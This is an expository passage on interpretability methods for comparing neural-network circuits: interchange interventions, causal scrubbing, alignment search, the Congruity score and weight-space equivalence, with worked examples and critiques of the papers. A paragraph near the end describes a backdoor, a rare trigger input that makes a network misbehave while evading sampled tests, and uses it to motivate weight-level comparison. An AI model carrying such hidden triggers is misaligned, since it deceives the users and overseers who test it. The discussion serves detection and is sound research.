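An algorithm can describe a network's behaviour well without being an abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden units compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ and $x_1+x_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and its output is half their sum. Geiger and colleagues present an algorithm that decides which input is larger, and then returns that input, as an abstraction of this network. The algorithm gives the right answer on every normal run, but it doesn't seem to meet their own definition of an abstraction. Suppose we run the network on (1, 2) and give the two difference units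 the values they have on (4, 1), which are 3 and 0. The algorithm now takes the first input to be the larger and returns 1, while the network returns (3 + 0 + 3)/2 = 3, which is neither of its inputs. An algorithm that stores the difference $|x_1-x_2|$, adds it to $x_1+x_2$ and returns half the total does fit.

### Swapping a stored subtotal

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we think a hidden unit $h$ stores $a+b$. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, $S=a+b$, and outputs $S+c$. The alignment map pairs $S$ with $h$.

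On (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. To test whether $h$ stores $a+b$, we run the network on (4, 5, 6), record $h$, and then run it on (1, 2, 3) again with $h$ set to the recorded value. If the hypothesis is right, $h$ now stores 9, and adding $c=3$ gives 12. If the output is still 6, nothing later in the network uses $h$.

This is an *interchange intervention*. The *base* is the input whose run we change, and the *source* is the input that supplies the new value. As in resample ablation, the new value comes from a real run, but combining it with the rest of the base run can still create a state that no single input would.

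An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it seems. If $h$ held $b+c$, its new value would be 11, and 11 + 1 is also 12. If it held $a+c$, the sum would be 10 + 2. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. The source (4, 7, 5) tells the hypotheses apart:

| What $h$ holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 5) |
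|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the output uses | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $a+b$ | 12 | 14 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 13 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 11 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 16 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\text{IIA}=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{out}(L_i)=\text{out}(H_{\omega(i)})\}\Big].$$

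$P$ is the distribution of interventions. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. An algorithm whose IIA is high enough is an *approximate abstraction*. Because IIA is an average, a rare failure hardly lowers it, whereas *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) measures the largest error. The average also depends on $P$, so the wrong hypothesis $b+c$ would score highly on a test set full of pairs like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Beckers and Halpern raise a similar worry about convenient probabilities.

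Checking every swap is feasible only for tiny problems. Geiger and colleagues use *hierarchical equality*, in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one pair's result, and 531,441 for swapping both results from separate sources. They built a network by hand to follow the algorithm, with four first-layer neurons for each pair, and verified that it matches the algorithm on every combination.

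### Two circuits and one algorithm

A second adding network might store $2(a+b)$ somewhere else and halve it before adding $c$. If the alignment map divides the stored value by 2, the same algorithm predicts the result of every swap, so both networks realise it even though they have different weights and store the value in different places. A network whose only hidden unit holds $b+c$ gives the same sums but doesn't realise this algorithm, because no function of $b+c$ recovers $a+b$.

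The OR network, with its two paths from $x$ to the output, shows that it also matters whether we test a circuit alone or inside the intact network. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, $m=x$, and returns $m$. Either path realises this algorithm perfectly when we ablate the other to zero, so the two count as the same. In the intact network, aligning $m$ with $h_1$ fails when the base is 1 and the source is 0, because $h_2$ keeps the output at 1. IIA is then 75% over the four combinations of base and source, but two of these use the same input for both and so can't fail. Aligning $m$ with $h_1$ and $h_2$ together raises IIA to 100%, so the two paths jointly play one role in the intact network.

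We also have to choose the algorithm, and a coarse enough one fits every network that has the right behaviour. A model with only an input and an output does this. Geiger and colleagues show that ordinary circuit discovery adds just one variable to that model, a switch for whether the rest of the network is ablated. Every circuit that fully preserves a behaviour fits the resulting three-variable model. Sharing an algorithm is therefore informative only if the algorithm has intermediate steps that could have been different.

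If we fix the algorithm in advance, the circuits that realise it form a well-defined class, even with a cutoff such as 95% IIA. We compare each circuit with the algorithm rather than with other circuits, so small differences can't add up along a chain. But if two circuits count as equivalent whenever they share *any* algorithm, transitivity fails again. Suppose network $A$ computes $a+b$ and adds $c$ directly at the output. $B$ computes $a+b$, then the total, and passes the total to the output. $C$ computes the total in one step and passes it to the output. $A$ and $B$ share the algorithm that stores $a+b$, and $B$ and $C$ share the one that stores the total, but $A$ and $C$ have no intermediate step in common. Comparing sets of implementations avoids having to name an algorithm, but to claim that two circuits have the same causal roles, we have to specify those roles.

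### Causal scrubbing: which inputs can trade places

The same reasoning gives a criterion for inputs. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) proposes an algorithm for testing what information each part of a model holds. A hypothesis is again an algorithm plus an assignment of network parts to its variables. It puts two inputs in the same class at a node if they give that node's variable the same value. If $h$ stores $a+b$, then (1, 2, 3), (0, 3, 8) and (2, 1, 7) are in the same class at $h$, because $a+b=3$ in all of them.

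*Causal scrubbing* tests whether inputs in a class really are interchangeable. It starts at the output and works back through the network:

1. For connections that the hypothesis leaves out, it substitutes activations from inputs chosen at random.
2. For connections that the hypothesis includes, it picks a random input from the same class at the receiving node and uses that input's activations.
3. It repeats this for the nodes that supply those activations, until it reaches the input.

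Causal scrubbing ultimately intervenes on every connection in the network. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as before, and the score is the share of its performance that remains. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* posts apply the method to a small language model that continues repeated text and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

Having the same value is an equivalence relation, so each node sorts the inputs into separate classes without a threshold. The classes differ between nodes. In the sum, (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) are equivalent at $h$ but not at the output, where the first gives 6 and the second gives 11. A model can therefore process two inputs in the same way at one step and differently at another, so comparing them at each step is more useful than computing one overlap score for the whole circuit.

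However, a good scrubbing score doesn't show that the classes are as large as they could be. Consider the hypothesis that $h$ stores $a$ and $b$ separately. Its classes are subsets of the $a+b$ classes, so every swap it allows at $h$ is also allowed by the $a+b$ hypothesis. If $h$ really stores $a+b$, both hypotheses pass. A hypothesis that puts every input in its own class allows no real swaps, so it can't fail. A good score is evidence that the inputs within a class are interchangeable, but not that the model treats inputs from different classes differently.

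Interchange interventions test whether interventions on the high-level algorithm and on the network correspond, because they check for a predicted change in the output, such as 12 instead of 6. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing doesn't establish this correspondence, because it uses the algorithm only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it.

If one algorithm has a high IIA on two circuits, a researcher can predict how the tested kinds of swap will affect both. They can also translate an intervention on one circuit into an intervention on the other through the algorithm's variable. They can't conclude that the circuits run only this algorithm, since several algorithms can fit even a very small network. A low IIA doesn't rule the algorithm out either, because the alignment map may be wrong. The Stanford AI Lab blog post *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls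 this a clear limitation of the early work, in which researchers had to guess which alignments to test and could miss real causal structure.

### Any network, any algorithm

The obvious remedy is to search for the alignment map. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so *distributed alignment search* (DAS) first rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates and then swaps some of them. It learns the rotation by gradient descent so that the swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts. Researchers used DAS to find a rotation under which the hierarchical equality algorithm fits a trained network, even though the algorithm isn't apparent from the network's raw weights.

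But the search optimises the very agreement that counts as evidence. With a powerful enough map, it may succeed whatever the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen. In place of a rotation, they allow any invertible function $\phi_\ell$ of layer $\ell$'s activations. The test computes $\phi_\ell$ for the base and the source, swaps the chosen coordinates, and applies $\phi_\ell^{-1}$ to get a state that the rest of the network can process. They show that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, for all interventions built from values that real inputs produce, under five assumptions:

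- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely satisfy the second. They concede that the third can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some tokens first, although this seems rare in practice. The last assumption restricts the theorem to networks and algorithms that already agree on every normal input, a limit that the slogan "any network, any algorithm" leaves out.

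The proof builds $\phi$ one layer at a time. Each layer's activations identify the input, so $\phi$ can act as a lookup table that puts the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and everything else in the spare ones. In the sum, the coordinates for (1, 2, 3) would be the number 3 and a code for the whole input. Swapping in the 9 from (4, 5, 6) gives a combination that no real input has, so $\phi^{-1}$ can be defined to send it to a state from which the remaining layers output 12. The network doesn't have to store $a+b$, because the alignment map computes it.

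This is a serious problem for circuit equivalence. If every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, then any two such networks share every algorithm. Having the same causal roles would then amount to computing the same function, and quicksort and mergesort would again count as equivalent.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find such a map, since an existence proof doesn't show this. They compared no transformation, a linear map (a rotation or reflection) and a non-linear map (an invertible neural network). They trained small three-layer networks on the hierarchical equality task to over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which earlier work had taken as information about where the network stores its variables. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. A non-linear map also reached over 80% IIA on a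 network with random weights, though this was the best of five runs.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% for all three kinds of map. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists if its assumptions hold, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their invertible network was too small to express it.

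They also tested IOI on Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave it to B") or ABBA. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million never did. Yet non-linear alignment maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size, which can't do the task, so the maps must have supplied much of the computation themselves. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

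### Restricting the alignment map

Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks store information, not that it is useless. Each way of avoiding the trivial result makes a different assumption.

Most researchers allow only **linear maps**, which assumes that a network keeps each variable in its own linear subspace, a set of directions in activation space. The Pythia results give this assumption some support. The largest model began to learn IOI around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end, as a sensible measure should. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's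 accuracy, so they may be learning part of the task themselves.

If we allow only linear maps, we can miss a shared algorithm when one network stores a variable non-linearly. Researchers have reported such storage in recurrent networks, and have found numbers arranged on a helix and days of the week on a circle in language models. A linear map can swap the whole plane that contains the circle, so the circle isn't a clear counterexample. Geiger and colleagues still consider the linear restriction too strong to build into the theory. They would treat each proposed way of dividing up the activations as a hypothesis to test, but a high IIA can't test it if the maps are unrestricted.

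Linear maps can also be too permissive. Suppose a layer holds $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three units, and the next layer adds them all at once. Rotate the first two units to get the coordinates $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's and rotating back gives (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12. The output matches the algorithm that computes $a+b$ first for every base and source, and similar rotations work for $b+c$ and $a+c$. All three algorithms therefore have an IIA of 100%, although the network never computes a subtotal. Allowing only individual neurons would exclude these rotations, but we would then have to assume that networks keep their variables in separate neurons.

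Another option is to allow non-linear maps but **limit their complexity**. In the 410-million-parameter model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on, so the complexity a map needs does seem to reflect something about the model. This approach assumes that a network stores the information it uses in a form that is simple to read by the researcher's chosen measure, and nobody has a principled cutoff for how complex a map may be. The same argument arose earlier over *probes*, small models that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the property itself, even if the network doesn't use it. Proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and penalising the length of its description. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these settled the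 matter. To compare two circuits, it may be enough to use the same family of maps on both and on randomly initialised copies, and to reject any match that the random copies also achieve.

The remaining reply is to **test on held-out inputs**. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the network and of every input. But an ordinary train/test split isn't strict enough, because the learned maps generalised to unseen examples of the same kind. When Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on another, IIA was low on the new names. A map that had captured a general variable such as "the names come in the order ABAB" should have worked for them too.

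This reply assumes that a network encodes a variable the same way for all the inputs, so that a map learned on some of them will work on the rest. That is plausible for name order in a model that has learned IOI, but it is part of what we want to find out. A network that stored the order differently for common and rare names would fail the test even if it followed the algorithm on every input.

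## Same implementations: comparing models without interpreting them

Testing for causal roles requires someone to propose a candidate algorithm first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models run the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They accept that a positive answer wouldn't explain how either model works. But it would let a researcher interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one.

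The principle is that two algorithms are equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that every network that implements one also implements the other. Having some implementations in common isn't enough. For example, every network that stores $a+b$ and then adds $c$ also implements the coarser algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step. But some networks that implement the coarser algorithm never store $a+b$, so the two algorithms aren't equivalent. Having exactly the same implementations is a transitive relation, unlike sharing some algorithm.

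### Circuits and their implementations

Sun and Toneva define a circuit more loosely than most researchers do. A circuit of a model $h$ on a task $S$ is any causal model with real-valued variables that takes each input $s$ from $S$ and outputs exactly $h(s)$. It can be any size, so even a single step that computes $h$ is a circuit. An *interpretation* $A$ is a simpler causal model that abstracts the circuit with an output error of at most $\eta$.

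We fix a circuit's variables, which are like an architecture, and let the functions $F$ between them vary, like weights. We also choose a class $\Pi$ of permitted alignment maps. $F$ is an *implementation* of $A$ if $A$ is an interpretation of the resulting circuit under at least one map in $\Pi$. We write $\Pi^{-1}(A)$ for the set of all such $F$.

The distance $d(F,F')$ compares the values that the variables take on the task's inputs. To compare whole sets, Sun and Toneva use the *Hausdorff distance*:

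$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)=\max\Big(\sup_{F\in X_1}\inf_{F'\in X_2}d(F,F'),\ \sup_{F'\in X_2}\inf_{F\in X_1}d(F,F')\Big),$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two implementation sets. For each member of one set, find the nearest member of the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these gaps, in either direction, so one stray implementation can make it large. Two interpretations are *ε-approximately equivalent* if it is below $\varepsilon$. As with other tolerances, this isn't transitive.

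The *interpretive compression* $\kappa$ of $A$ is the diameter of its implementation set, meaning the largest distance between any two of its implementations.

For example, networks with one hidden unit can add three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, each from 1 to 9, using different algorithms. Algorithm $A_1$ stores $a+b$ in the unit, and $A_2$ stores $b+c$. If the alignment maps must use the unit's value unchanged, each algorithm has only one implementation, so both have a compression of 0. The distance between the algorithms, measured by the largest difference on any input, is the largest value of $|a-c|$, which is 8. If the maps may instead divide the stored value by any constant from 1 to 2, a unit implementing $A_1$ can hold any value from $a+b$ to $2(a+b)$. The distance then rises to 16, and each algorithm's compression rises to 18.

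At one extreme, the interpretation is the circuit itself and $\Pi$ contains one map, so the circuit's only implementation is itself and compression is 0. At the other, the interpretation is a single step from input to output and $\Pi$ contains every map, so every circuit with the right outputs is an implementation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem on non-linear maps implies that using a more detailed algorithm doesn't help if $\Pi$ is unrestricted.

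Sun and Toneva also prove that the level of detail must be fixed. If we could choose it freely, any two models with the same outputs would count as equivalent, since both fit the one-step description. A third model could also run both circuits side by side and average their outputs, which would make each circuit an abstraction of it. Equivalence therefore depends on the chosen variables and maps. To compare models with different architectures, we also have to consider how the second model's algorithm could run on the first model's variables.

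### From implementations to representations

Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm, so Sun and Toneva compare hidden representations instead. In their theory, an $(L,\delta)$-*representation* simplifies a circuit into a chain of $L$ layers. Each layer $v_k$ must come with two linear maps, $A_k$ and $B_k$, such that

$$\|A_kv_k-h\|<\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|B_kh-v_k\|<\delta.$$

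The first map predicts the output from the layer, and the second recovers the layer from the output. Neither may lengthen any vector (their operator norms are at most 1).

To compare two models, join all the layers of each into one long vector, $H_1$ or $H_2$. Their *representation similarity*, which is really a distance, is

$$d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)=\max\Big(\inf_{\|A\|\le1}\|AH_1-H_2\|,\ \inf_{\|B\|\le1}\|H_1-BH_2\|\Big).$$

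The measure fits the best linear map from each model's representations to the other's and keeps the worse of the two results. It ignores rotations but not scale, so a network that stores $2(a+b)$ is some distance from one that stores $a+b$, even if an alignment map could halve the value.

**Main Result 1** gives an upper bound on the distance between two interpretations:

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)\le\kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta.$$

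Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the two compressions, both on the first circuit's variables. The error $\omega$ is the largest loss in recovering the measured part of a circuit from its representation. The errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ come from the definition of a representation, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two models' outputs. The proof picks one implementation of each algorithm and bounds the distance between them with the last five terms. Every other implementation of $A_1$ or $A_2$ is within $\kappa_1$ or $\kappa_2$, respectively, of the chosen one.

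This bound can be very loose. In the adding example with rescaling, the compressions alone add up to 36, but the true distance is 16. Comparing $A_1$ with itself gives a bound of at least 36, even though the distance is 0. A small $d_{\text{repr}}$ therefore doesn't establish equivalence unless both compressions are also small.

**Main Result 2** is meant to show that equivalent interpretations must have similar representations. Write $\sigma$ for the combined error $\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$. Any two ε-approximately equivalent interpretations must satisfy

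$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)-\sigma}{1+\Lambda}.$$

The map that turns the first model's circuit into its representation has a constant $\Lambda$, which limits how much the representation can change when the circuit changes by a given amount. If $\Lambda$ is large, a small difference between implementations could explain a large difference between representations.

However, a lemma in the paper's appendix makes this bound trivial. It proves that $d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)\le\sigma$ for any two models that meet the assumptions, because one can map the first model's representation to its output (error $\delta_1$), switch to the second model's output (error $\Delta$), and map that to the second model's representation (error $\delta_2$). The numerator in Main Result 2 is therefore never positive, so the result only guarantees that $\varepsilon$ is at least some number that is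 zero or negative, which is true of any distance.

The problem is the requirement that the output determine each layer. The inputs (1, 1, 9) and (9, 1, 1) both add up to 11, but $a+b$ is 2 for the first and 10 for the second. Any map from the output gives both inputs the same value, so it must be wrong by at least 4 on one of them. $\delta$ can therefore be near 0 for a layer that holds only the final answer, but not for one that keeps a subtotal. The bounds allow almost anything unless $\delta$ is small, and a small $\delta$ means the representations contain little of the intermediate work that distinguishes one algorithm from another. Sun and Toneva present the two results as showing that representation similarity is necessary and sufficient for equivalence. The upper bound supports this only when compression and the error terms are small, and the lower bound doesn't support it.

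### Congruity

The practical method, *Congruity*, doesn't depend on either bound. A distance between two models is hard to judge on its own, so Congruity compares it with the distance between variants of the same model. In their conference slides, Sun and Toneva give the intuition that if two models share an algorithm, suitable changes to one should make it "look like" the other.

Given models $h_1$ and $h_2$, each of $n$ rounds works as follows:

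1. Make two variants of $h_1$ and two of $h_2$, changing only what shouldn't affect the algorithm.
2. Add 1 to a running total $s$ if the first variant of $h_1$ is at least as close to the second variant of $h_1$ as it is to the first variant of $h_2$.
3. Do the same with the models' roles reversed.

After $n$ rounds the score is

$$1-\Big|\frac{s}{n}-1\Big|.$$

Steps 2 and 3 add a point with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, so $s/n$ estimates $p_1+p_2$. If the two models can't be told apart, a variant is equally likely to be closer to either side, so both probabilities are ½, $s/n$ is about 1, and the score is 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, both probabilities are 1, $s/n$ is 2, and the score is 0.

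| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $s/n$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row reflects a flaw in the formula. Suppose the variants of $h_1$ all lie close together at the centre of a sphere, and those of $h_2$ are scattered over its surface in many dimensions. Two points on the surface are usually farther from each other than from the centre. Variants of $h_1$ are then always closer to each other than to variants of $h_2$, but variants of $h_2$ are nearly always closer to variants of $h_1$ than to each other. The score is therefore about 1 even though the two groups never mix. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would avoid this problem.

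A high score is also weaker evidence than a low one, because the method treats a failure to find a difference as a sign of equivalence. A distance that returned random numbers would give every pair of models a score near 1.

**Main Result 3** connects $p_1$ to the theory. Let $R_1$ and $R_1^*$ be the representations of two random implementations of $A_1$, and $R_2$ that of a random implementation of $A_2$. Then

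$$p_1\ge1-\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\Big(\Pr\big[d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_1^*)>\kappa_1+\varepsilon\big]+\Pr\big[d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)<d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)-\varepsilon\big]\Big).$$

Variants of a model will usually be closer to each other than to a model with a different algorithm. The first probability covers exceptions where the variants' representations are unusually far apart, and the second covers those where an implementation of the other algorithm happens to have a similar representation.

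The result can't be right as printed, because a very large $\varepsilon$ makes both probabilities 0. Then $p_1$ would be 1 for every pair, including a model compared with itself, where it should be ½. The argument works only if $\kappa_1+2\varepsilon\le d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)$, so the two algorithms' implementation sets must be farther apart than the first set is wide. The adding example with rescaling fails this condition, since 18 is more than 16. Even the corrected version only predicts when Congruity will detect a difference, and doesn't show that a high score means two algorithms are the same.

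### Six ways to detect a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on a task where they knew the right answer. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check the result in different ways, such as testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two, which Sun and Toneva describe as counting-based, look for duplicates. One of these replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any count appears twice.

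Each of six algorithms was compiled into a transformer, and 100 new networks were trained to match its internal steps under interchange interventions. The 600 networks had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads per layer and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 dimensions, and all were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high when both models came from the same algorithm and low when they didn't. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one. If we assume that models were closer to their own variants in at least half of comparisons, a score of $C$ means that they were closer in a fraction $1-C/2$ of them, which is about 79% for two different sorting algorithms and over 99% for sorting against counting.

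The low scores are the informative ones because Sun and Toneva made only one set of 100 networks for each algorithm. Comparing an algorithm with itself draws both sides from the same set, so by symmetry the score should be close to 1 whatever the distance measures. The separation between algorithms is more impressive because the networks in each set vary so much in size. The intermediate score for the sorting algorithms makes sense because they share their first step.

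But all 100 networks for an algorithm learned to match the same compiled transformer, so they may also share its way of encoding values. A harder test would be to have two people write the same algorithm separately and check whether networks made from the two versions have high congruity with each other.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 and Pythia

For trained language models, Sun and Toneva used the IOI task to compare GPT-2 small and medium with several sizes of Pythia. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of selected attention heads outside its IOI circuit with outputs from a prompt with the names swapped. They then measured representation similarity on 200 sentences.

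Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, compared with 0.13 between families. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-2.8b and Pythia-160M are equivalent on this task and that it's therefore enough to interpret the smaller one.

The expected grouping comes from earlier circuit studies. Merullo and colleagues reproduced GPT-2 small's circuit in GPT-2 medium with "minor differences", and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found a consistent algorithm across sizes of Pythia. Neither study gives strong evidence that the two families use *different* algorithms. Tigges and colleagues name one clear difference, in the heads that make a repeated name less likely. These heads lower the probability of the wrong name in Pythia, which helps, but of the right name in the original GPT-2 circuit, which hurts.

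But GPT-2 medium also has a head that lowers the wrong name's logit, and Merullo and colleagues found that this head matters most to the model's logit difference. In this respect GPT-2 medium is more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small, yet Congruity groups it with GPT-2 small. Pythia-160M did have a raised score with GPT-2 medium, but so did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva can't explain either raised score, but suggest that the heads that copy names may be subtly similar.

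The families also differ in training data and architecture, and these differences could easily affect a linear comparison of representations. Models that learned from the same text may represent names in similar ways, even if they use those representations differently. Sun and Toneva answer several likely questions in an appendix, including whether linear maps are enough for harder tasks, but they don't address this possibility. A useful control would be a task that GPT-2 and Pythia are known to solve in the same way. If their congruity on that task were still about 0.13, the IOI result would reflect differences between the families and be little evidence about their algorithms.

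Matching representations can also mislead in the other direction, because an alignment can succeed between representations with little information in common. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection and check whether the combination works. Smith, Mannering and Marcu report in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching succeeds between models with very different biases, and that even clustered random noise can be stitched into image classifiers. Stitching is a looser test than requiring a close linear match in both directions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Congruity.

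### Comparing tasks within GPT-2

Sun and Toneva also ask whether a hard task can be reduced to an easier one. They compare next-token prediction by GPT-2 on 100 sentences of web text with labeling words by part of speech. Given "tree:noun; run:verb; quick:adverb; fluffy:", the model should answer "adjective". They expected the two tasks to be most alike for tokens that depend mainly on grammar.

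The control, congruity over all tokens, was 0.48. Articles and prepositions scored no higher. Sentence-ending punctuation scored significantly higher, as did closing brackets and quotation marks, both with a medium effect size. Other punctuation and opening brackets had a small effect. This pattern fits the prediction, though the fit depends on a rough judgement of which tokens are grammatical. The theory doesn't obviously apply here either, because it assumes two models with similar outputs on a shared task, and a part of speech is a different kind of output from the next word.

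In the control, GPT-2 predicting arbitrary text had a congruity of 0.48 with GPT-2 labelling parts of speech, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia had only 0.13 when both were doing IOI. We would expect this if Congruity depended more on the model than on the algorithm it was running. But the two experiments are set up differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

### Making variants of an unknown algorithm

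Congruity can only work if a model's variants run the same algorithm as the original model. For the language models, Sun and Toneva made variants by changing heads outside a circuit that others had already found. If that circuit is missing a head that matters, some variants may no longer run the original algorithm.

They reply that Congruity doesn't need a minimal circuit, only individual components whose removal doesn't affect behaviour. Those are much easier to find, but components that are unimportant one at a time can matter together, like the two paths in the OR network. Checking the output of every variant would reveal this problem, but not one where a backup component takes over and produces the same answer in a different way.

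Changing unused heads also reaches only a small part of an algorithm's implementation set, since the working heads stay as they are. Sun and Toneva argue that some intervention leads from a model to each of its algorithm's other implementations. This is true if the intervention may replace every function in the network, which is far more than their IOI experiment does. They also estimate how many random interventions are needed to cover the set. If we divide it into $C$ regions, and the least likely has probability $p_{\min}$, then

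$$m\ge\frac{\ln C+\ln(1/q)}{p_{\min}}$$

samples are enough to reach every region with probability at least $1-q$. For 100 equally likely regions and 95% confidence, that is about 760 variants. The IOI experiment used ten per model.

The score also depends on the size of the changes. If we disturb only a few idle heads, a model's variants will be almost identical, and any consistent difference between two models will push the score towards 0. Larger changes spread the variants out, so the two models' variants are more likely to overlap and the score tends to rise. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level at which Congruity compares algorithms depends entirely on the interventions. Two researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same pair of models because they disturbed different heads.

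## Same function in the weights: equivalence without a dataset

Congruity, interchange interventions and edge overlap all involve running models on a sample of inputs, so they can't detect a mechanism that none of those inputs triggers. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, except that it returns 0 when the third is 7,777. If one input in a million triggers this exception, a random test of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing it. Someone who plants a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on, will choose a trigger that ordinary tests miss.

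A network's weights determine what it does on every input, including inputs nobody tested. This is the reason to compare two networks' weights instead of their behavior on a sample of inputs. But many different sets of weights compute the same function, so we first have to know which differences between weights change the function.

### Changing the weights but not the function

In a ReLU network, we can reorder a layer's hidden units without changing the function, as long as their weights and biases move with them. We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any $c>0$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, because $\text{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. For example, $0.1\,\text{ReLU}(10x)$ and $10\,\text{ReLU}(0.1x)$ are the same function, but the cosine similarity between their weights, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), is only 0.02. Rescaling doesn't work with tanh, but we can flip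 the signs of a unit's bias and all its weights, because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$.

We can chain and undo these changes, so they define an equivalence relation with no threshold. If no other changes preserve the function, then two networks with the same function have the same units apart from order and scale. This would give us the map between the parts of two models that an edge comparison lacks.

Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for a tanh network with one hidden layer, exchanging hidden units and flipping signs produces every equivalent set of weights, provided the network is irreducible, meaning that no smaller network computes the same function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) restates the theorem. An irreducible network with ten hidden units has $2^{10}\times10!$ equivalent sets of weights, or about 3.7 billion.

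Fefferman extended this to tanh networks of any depth. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* requires that all biases in a layer be nonzero and differ in absolute value, that no weight be zero, and that the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit never be a simple fraction. Randomly chosen weights almost surely meet these conditions, but a circuit doesn't, because zero ablation sets most of its connections to zero.

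Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, looked for weaker conditions. They still have to rule out *clones*, which are units in the same layer with the same bias and incoming weights, because only the sum of two clones' outgoing weights affects the function. The hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the OR network are clones. The output unit behaves identically whether it fires when $h_1+h_2\ge ¾$ or when $2h_1+0h_2\ge ¾$, so a model with two paths and a model with one compute the same function.

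For some nonlinearities, excluding clones isn't enough. The clipped ReLU, $\rho(t)=\min\{1,\max\{0,t\}\}$, satisfies

$$\rho(t)=\tfrac12\rho(2t)+\tfrac12\rho(2t-1).$$

We can therefore replace one unit with two as often as we like, so the function doesn't determine the number of units. Vlačić and Bölcskei construct other nonlinearities for which excluding clones *is* enough, including some within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the clipped ReLU. With one of these, the single unit and its replacement pair differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on any input. They are different networks under the theorem, though nobody could tell them apart in practice. Trained networks agree only approximately, so we can learn little about them directly from exact theorems like this one.

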